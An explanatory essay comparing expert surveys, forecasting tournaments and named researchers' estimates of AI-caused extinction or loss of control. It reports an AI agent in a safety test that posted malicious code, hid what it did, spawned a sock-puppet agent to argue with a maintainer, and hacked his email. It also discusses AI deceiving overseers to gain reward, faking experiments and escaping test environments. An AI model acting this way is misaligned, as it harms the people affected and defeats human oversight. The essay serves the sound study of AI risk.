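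These checks are fairly reassuring about characteristics that AI Impacts could observe, such as where people worked or studied, but less informative about private attitudes. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that framing questions in terms of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom AI Impacts invited to take part, read the questions and declined to answer them. If sceptics leave for that reason, the remaining sample is more worried, though the high completion rate suggests that few people quit after starting the survey. The article also linked the view of AI as an existential threat to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons. One of the survey's two funders, Open Philanthropy, has close ties to the movement.

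In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the result doesn't depend on one peculiar question. Everyone who completed the survey estimated the chance of something like extinction in two different ways, and the four versions of the question produced similar answers. This is a good answer to the objection that a single badly worded question produced the 5 percent, but it doesn't address the critics' broader complaint, because all four versions mention extinction. A British team tested that complaint in 2024 by asking researchers about AI without mentioning extinction.

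### What worries researchers when nobody suggests an answer

A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

The researchers also answered an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted 3,718 replies by hand after automated methods had worked poorly. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of replies, alignment and control for 4.0 percent, and people losing agency or meaning to automation for 1.0 percent. Together, these last three categories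 cover at most 8.4 percent of replies.

Karanam presents this as a "clear corrective" to the media's interest in extinction. It probably is one, as a description of what researchers spend their time worrying about. More people will talk about extinction if the question mentions it, and few raised the subject themselves when asked the open question.

The British survey's result is consistent with AI Impacts' figures. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and the chance of widespread AI misinformation at 99 percent, and reasonably say that misinformation worries her most, without revealing her probability for any other risk. False information also came first when AI Impacts asked people in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, with 86 percent calling for substantial or extreme concern. Many of the same people who put misinformation at the top also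 gave extinction a probability of 5 percent or more. The British survey therefore shows almost nothing about how likely researchers think a loss of control is, and Karanam herself says the replies are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risks, not as predictions.

The answers also date from before AI models that reason at length became common, and long before OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments. A survey reported in November 2026 may show some of the change since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

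The closest earlier figure comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", while 39 percent wanted faster progress. The rise from 35 percent to more than half shows a trend only if the two surveys reached similar people and asked similar questions. A person could think slower progress would be better for humanity and still oppose any policy to bring it about. Neither figure is a probability, and someone might support a slowdown because they fear losing control or unemployment.

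### Superforecasters against experts

Respondents to the surveys described so far only had to give a number. The 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, began with their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their figures over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning and, for dates after 2030, rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. They hoped that months of argument, with rewards on offer, would either bring the forecasts of superforecasters and experts closer together or make clear why they differed.

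On AI, the two groups barely converged. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives the median probability that AI causes each of them:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
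| Catastrophe caused by AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is 37 times as high for 2050 and 200 times as high for 2030. Ratios between very small probabilities are unreliable, since few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. But the pattern suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about how soon AI could become dangerous.

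Individual forecasts also varied widely. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of all participants' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. The experts' median is uncertain because there were only 29 of them. Grace and her co-authors give a 95 percent interval of 0.49 to 10 percent, which is roughly how far the median might move if the organisers had recruited a different 29 experts of the same kind. The superforecasters' interval is 0.10 to 0.75 percent. The two intervals overlap slightly, so a very unlucky draw could account for the gap between the groups.

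Other specialists' estimates were closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. People who studied nuclear or biological risks gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and 15 people who studied existential risk in general gave 4.75 percent. Expertise may make people more worried, but people who are already worried about human extinction are also more likely to study it. The tournament's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

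After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants a question closer in form to the running example. Participants were to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world about as much. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and their median for 2200 was 3 percent. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, and their median for 2200 was 7 percent. These increases probably overstate the effect of assuming AGI a little, because the question that assumed it counted human extinction from any cause, not only from AI.

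The superforecasters put the risk low even assuming that AGI arrives well before the end of the century, so most of their disagreement with the experts isn't about whether AGI will arrive. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. For the risk by 2200, the experts' estimate was only a little over twice the superforecasters'. Only 21 to 23 experts answered these questions, so the ratios would change considerably if a few of them changed their minds.

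The tournament offers little basis for deciding which group to believe. Superforecasters earned that name mostly by forecasting political and economic questions with short deadlines. The participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates than the rest, with medians of 0.088 percent among superforecasters and 0.24 percent among AI experts, but the AI expert median comes from only five people. The organisers say it is unclear how accurate any of the forecasts will prove. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not take most of the recent evidence into account.

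The superforecasters still made AI a funding priority despite their low estimates of its risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. A likely reason is that they considered AI underfunded compared with older dangers.

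### The summit survey and its guest list

The highest median comes from people who work on these risks. The 59 published answers to the survey for the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security had a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and all of them between 5 and 95 percent. More answers were in the twenties than in any other ten-point band, but there was a second cluster at 50 percent and above, including nine answers of 70 percent or more.

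Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, though the correlation between expected date and probability was weak (−0.25). The question also covered causes other than AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and assigned most of their probability to the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

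The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected and that publishing only the answers of people who gave permission had introduced further bias. In a sharper dispute in the comments under the results, one critic said that among people worried about AI, the organisers had favoured a particular circle around effective altruism, which he guessed accounted for about 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. He said they had then given attendees memos by prominent members of that circle to read, polled them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders.

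One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards that circle, but replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any of them. He also thought the answers showed wide disagreement, and they did range from 5 to 95 percent. The complaint about memos mainly concerned a different result, on how the field should spend its money. It is a weaker objection to the probabilities, because people in the field would usually have thought about those long before they saw the memos.

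Another commenter listed five groups that belonged in any survey of thinking about AI safety, and an attendee estimated that about two and a half of them were decently represented. The five included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect extinction if current methods continue, and campaigners for a pause in AI development. More attendees from either group would have raised the median. More academics who work on machine learning, another of the five, would probably have lowered it, judging by AI Impacts' surveys. The figure of 25 percent is therefore best read as the view of one influential network, which is more worried than AI researchers generally and less worried than some of its own critics.

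Selection can have an even stronger effect on people who don't work in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question before the event began. Their mean was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023, and their median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. People who choose to attend an event about AI existential risk are not a representative sample. But selection may explain only part of the difference. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

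### Where a 65 to 70 percent chance of losing control would fall

The studies differ so much in what they measured that the medians below shouldn't be averaged.

| Study | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or a similar outcome, four wordings | 5%, or 10% for inability to control AI | 38–51% gave at least 10% |
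| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Catastrophe from AI, no date | 10%, according to Globaia | – |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median 0.10–0.75% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median 0.49–10% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | Middle half 14–50%, range 5–95% |
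| University College London, summer 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | Nothing; they named their greatest worry | – | 3.4% named existential risk |

Taken at face value, a 65 to 70 percent chance of losing control is far above every median in the table. At the summit, it would have been higher than at least three quarters of the answers, though nine of the 59 people gave an estimate that high or higher. Such an estimate would be rarer among AI researchers. Their mean answer to the general question in 2023 was 16.2 percent, so at most a quarter of respondents could have answered 65 percent or above.

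The 65 to 70 percent estimate isn't directly comparable with most of the medians, because it applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, while they include the chance that nobody does. Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and that any loss of control would also happen by then. Her overall probability of losing control by 2100 is then 52 to 56 percent, just above the middle half of the summit's answers.

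She would look less extreme in the tournament, because it asked about extinction. If a quarter of losses of control ended in extinction, which is probably too many, she would put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 13 or 14 percent. That is four to five times the AI experts' median and about 35 times the superforecasters'.

AI Impacts' question about long-run outcomes is closer in form to the running example because it also assumes that very capable AI exists. But it asks about high-level machine intelligence, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The median researcher in 2023 gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching that threshold, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Some of the 5 percent who seem much calmer than the forecaster may have been picturing a much weaker system.

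The outcomes being estimated also differ. A researcher who doesn't count life under benevolent AI systems as severe disempowerment could answer 5 percent to all of AI Impacts' questions and still give a 65 percent chance that humans lose control. None of the studies in the table asked for the chance that humans lose control, so they can't show how many respondents with low answers would agree with the forecaster about it.

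## Why individual researchers give such different numbers

Surveys rarely record the reasons for an estimate, but some researchers have explained theirs in public. Two estimates may differ because the researchers answered different questions, or because they disagree about AI. Most of the disagreement about AI concerns how fast AI can improve AI, whether the good behaviour of present models will carry over to much stronger ones, whether AI can solve the alignment problem in time, and whether anyone will slow down AI development.

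### Christiano's six figures

Paul Christiano gave six different figures between September and November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover from the first of three lectures in Toronto. In a takeover, AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover.

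| Date | Figure | Outcome | Period | Assumption about developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None |
| 9 September | 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None |
| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years | They build AI as fast as they can |
| 16 November | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None |
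| 16 November | "Significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | One year | They take no precautions that would slow them much |
| 16 November | About one in three | Superintelligence exists | One year | They don't slow down |

The September figures come from a footnote in Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He gave the last three figures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

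News reports often loosened the condition on Christiano's estimate of near 50 percent. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as labs failing to take proactive steps. Christiano's own condition was more extreme, with developers building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he doesn't expect companies to go that fast, but thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the condition in full, but wrongly credits Christiano with Buck Shlegeris's estimate of a 20 percent chance that within a year people will be dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

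Christiano's 10 percent can't simply be divided by his one in three to find the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, because the one in three assumes that developers don't slow down and the 10 percent doesn't. Suppose there is an even chance that they slow down enough to rule out superintelligence that year, and that superintelligence, if it arrives, takes over within the year 60 percent of the time. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 10 percent, and the risk if developers don't slow down is 20 percent. These numbers fit everything Christiano said, but the 60 percent is twice the 30 percent that the division gives. Timing is another problem, because a system that arrives in the eleventh month might not take over until the fourteenth, after the year has ended.

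Comparing the 15 percent with the coin flip is also a mistake, because only the coin flip assumes a headlong race. The comparison makes his three-year risk seem to have more than tripled in two months. The two overall one-year figures are easier to compare, and they seem to have risen from 4 to about 10 percent. Even that rise is uncertain, because "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a loose description that also fits his September figure of 4 percent, which is closer to 10 than to 1 in ratio terms. He had also warned in September that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

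His other remarks are better evidence that he had become more worried. He told the Toronto audience that the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). On the podcast, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, as Constantin reports.

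Christiano thinks AI may soon do AI research itself and produce superintelligence within months. Current training methods could give such a system reasons to evade human control, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. Companies would also find it hard to stop partway, because others could steal their work and continue.

### From near certainty to near zero

Other researchers' estimates cover a much wider range, and few include a date.

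| Person or group | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The expected outcome | Human extinction | If developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |
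| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | None given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| David Dalrymple, AI safety researcher | 5% | "Doom" | None given |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | None given |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Won't happen | Human extinction | By 2030 |

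Axios lists the figures for Yampolskiy, Amodei and LeCun. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, and has compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. Over a long period, a modest yearly risk can produce a number like his. At a constant 9 percent a year, the cumulative risk reaches 99.99 percent in a century.

Bensinger and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a long period. They argue that AI won't stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. To support the first claim, they point out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. They also cite AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every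 human player in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is little evidence of how fast a system could learn to run a company or an army. But the forecast of extinction depends more on the claim that the goals will be wrong, which many people who expect superintelligence reject.

Hinton called his estimate of 10 to 20 percent a wild guess. He told CBS that almost all experts could agree only that the probability was more than 1 percent and less than 99, as Fortune reported in 2025. A year earlier, he had said that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but usually gave 10 to 20 percent to take account of people he knew who thought the risk was lower. His public figure is therefore partly an average of other people's opinions, and combining it with those people's own estimates would count their opinions twice.

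Turner's two estimates are hard to reconcile. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he wrote in September 2026 that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three, without giving a date. In October he gave the same figure for the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. Both figures can be exactly right only if nearly every takeover happens within ten years and kills everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, expects extinction after only about a quarter of takeovers. Turner was more likely giving a rough sense of the danger each time. He described the October figure as an intuitive judgement and said the outcome "depends on what we do next".

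Amodei's range, which he gave in a 2023 interview, covers people misusing AI and conflict between states as well as loss of control. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His figure is only a minimum, so he and Turner might not disagree.

LeCun considers any such number a wild guess. He has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, which makes the danger seem remote. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a narrower objection to an interview in which Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, suggested that the human species might not exist in five years. Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but he calls the focus on the end of the world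 absurd. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect humans to lose control of a superintelligence in 2045.

### How fast AI can improve AI

OpenAI has predicted that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. In September, Christiano forecast that this would take anywhere from several months to several years. Once that happens, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

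In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI software rapidly without many more computer chips or much new data from the world. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

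Researchers disagree partly because each improvement in AI software allows more research but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Suppose the software's efficiency doubles in six months, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes four and a half months and ten doublings take under two years. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes nine months and ten doublings take 57 years.

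Nobody has good measurements of how quickly the work gets harder. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks it suggests the process might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and a shortage of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in that. New evidence can change such views quickly. Dellinger quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who said, after reviewing research suggesting that AI was dramatically accelerating its own development, that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months.

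Patel began the discussion by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him and said that, unless AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control and misaligned AI systems will be in charge in a couple of years.

Disagreement about how fast AI will improve can change an estimate a good deal. Suppose two forecasters both see a 65 percent chance of losing control in the next three years if AI rapidly improves itself, and no chance in that period if it doesn't. One gives rapid self-improvement a 15 percent chance and the other 55 percent, so their three-year estimates are about 10 and 36 percent. But the first forecaster may expect the danger later, and the two might still agree on the chance that humans keep control of superintelligence whenever it arrives.

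### Whether good behaviour will carry over

Kokotajlo and Erdil also considered how AI systems would treat humans if they greatly outnumbered and outthought us. Most current models seem fairly nice. An optimist takes this as a sign of how their successors will behave, but a pessimist thinks it mainly shows that current models behave well under supervision.

Christiano worries that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, where reward is the score a training process gives to their work. An agent that learns to care about the score might deceive people or gain power over them whenever doing so raises the score. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton made a similar point in Toronto. He said that a system that gives answers people like isn't necessarily pursuing the goals they intended, and that there were few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling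 a more intelligent one.

In his lecture, Christiano described a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a challenge, an agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

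This failure is strong evidence that good behaviour in present models is unreliable, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because developers can study such failures and try to correct them. Pessimists reply that training against the failures people catch could also teach a model to hide the rest.

How much someone learns from a system's good behaviour depends on how they think a badly motivated system would behave. Suppose a model is equally likely to have good aims or to aim only for a high score. A model with good aims passes each test 99 percent of the time. An optimist thinks a model that aims only for a high score would pass half the time, so after ten independent passes he is 99.9 percent sure the model has good aims. A pessimist thinks such a model would pass 95 percent of the time, because it can predict what the testers are looking for, so after the same ten passes she is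 only 60 percent sure.

Even the optimist's conclusion applies only to the model that was tested. Geoffrey Irving thinks companies' alignment plans might work, but he told Reed there was no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI goes from human level to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether misalignment would slow down AI self-improvement, as it might if the AIs doing the research faked their experiments.

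### Whether AI can solve alignment in time

Christiano expects better scoring of models' work to help for the next few generations of models. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting humans control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, calls this the closest thing to a plan that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have.

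Two forecasters who agree on how likely each approach is to work could still give very different chances of keeping control, because they disagree about whether the approaches would fail together. Suppose developers could use three approaches at once, each with a 30 percent chance of working, and one success would be enough. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as a superintelligence seeing through every test, the chance is still 30 percent.

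AI help might raise these chances, but only if the AI can do alignment research and people can still trust it. People have time to check its proposals if AI takes ten years to go from that level to superintelligence, but they may have to accept many of them unchecked if it takes three months. Yoshua Bengio objects to the plan itself, and in an interview with Wiblin (2026) he called it absurd to race to get untrustworthy models to design their successors. He proposes starting with an honest predictor, called Scientist AI, that he thinks developers could turn into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and say the system might arrive too late to matter.

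Dalrymple is more hopeful about what AI systems will do. His estimate of the probability of doom had fallen to 5 percent by July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). His argument depends on whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared ideas of what is good and form coalitions to defend against dangerous systems. If they can, the world could survive some misaligned systems. But people would rely on AI systems for protection, and might no longer be able to correct or replace them. So Dalrymple's 5 percent doesn't imply a 95 percent chance that humans keep control in the sense of the running example.

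### Whether anyone will slow down

Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano doesn't expect development to slow soon. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company with weak security paused because its models had become dangerous, a rival could steal its work and carry on. Christiano admits few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

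Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Irving told Reuters that they meant "don't speed up a lot", and that the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement to slow down. Both companies launched new models that month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. A forecaster who believes Amodei should give humans a better chance of keeping control than one who believes Irving, even if the two agree on everything technical.

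Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe what a real slowdown might look like in their scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they discuss with Rodriguez and Cox. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and each can check that the other complies. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

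Dalrymple thinks global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible, yet gives one of the lowest estimates in the table, because he relies on AI systems rather than governments to cooperate. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that good odds would require far more than moderate prudence, and that much could still go wrong even if people did everything basically right, unless countries cooperated to an almost unprecedented degree. Ball and Mowshowitz could agree on how prudent companies will be and still give very different numbers.

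### Two groups that argued for two months

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement between people concerned about AI risk and sceptics. It ran in April and May 2023, after the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute chose 22 participants for their opposing views. The 11 in the "concerned" group were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

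For this question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years. A comfortable life under AI rulers would not count, so someone sceptical of catastrophe could still expect humans to lose control.

The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their long-term forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. They expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. By 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments, which is relevant to the question about evaluators, but breaking out is easier than surviving outside while people try to shut the agents down.

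Neither group moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the journal version by Rosenberg (2025), describes the study as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that powerful AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important work by 2100. According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), they disagreed more about the long-term future and about who had to prove their case.

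The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. 80,000 Hours highlighted this finding in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), after interviewing the economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the study. Many of the sceptics seem to have expected change to come slowly, so they put much of the danger after 2100. The longer period explains only part of the convergence, because the two questions also covered different outcomes.

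The disagreement about who had to prove their case is harder to resolve. Someone who starts from how rarely anything has threatened humanity's survival will want strong evidence before giving AI even a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Equally strong evidence would be needed to bring the estimate below 10 percent for someone who thinks building anything smarter than humans is dangerous until proven safe. Nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to show which starting point is right, which may be why the short-term questions closed so little of the gap.

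## Testing how reliable the estimates are

When two forecasters disagree and neither can persuade the other, their past forecasts may show which of them to trust. If a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Nobody can check an estimated 30 to 35 percent chance of keeping control against a track record, because there will be at most one outcome to compare it with. If humans lose control, there may be nobody left to record that outcome. Asking more people doesn't help, because all their forecasts would be about the same event.

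A single outcome would still give some evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives humans a 32.5 percent chance of keeping control, another gives 90 percent, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right about AI. If humans keep control, the reader should become 73 percent confident in the second forecaster, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.325) is about 0.73. If humans lose it, the reader should become 87 percent confident in the first. Neither result would show that 32.5 percent was a better estimate than 25 or 40 percent.

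Forecasts for a particular year resolve when the year ends. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 0.5 percent chance of unrecoverable loss of control by the end of the year. She meant that AI systems would be operating outside any person's or organisation's control, and that even a highly coordinated effort by the US military couldn't destroy them or regain control of them.

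If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 0.5 percent and another puts it at 4 percent, a year without a disaster is weak evidence about which of them is right. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.995 and the second gave it 0.96, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. The ratio would reach 10 to 1 only after about 64 such years in a row. Researchers therefore have to test forecasters on other questions.

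### Track records on AI progress

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected AI progress to be faster than it was.

Forecasters soon began to err in the opposite direction. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters were the least accurate. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

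The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced a similar result. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned what AI could do:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
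| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raise all of these scores together, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to four. The mistake was also specific to AI, since the same participants were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the price was $7.50.

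Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute says these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. For AI, predicting no change means predicting that humans will stay in control, which would be correct every year until they lost it.

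The tournament's participants mostly thought extinction from AI was unlikely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the 2025 forecasts of a much more worried group. Three quarters of these 421 people saw a more than 10 percent chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome as bad as extinction, and half of them expected such AI by 2030. Most had heard about the survey through the newsletter or X posts of its organiser, AI Digest.

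| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
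| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

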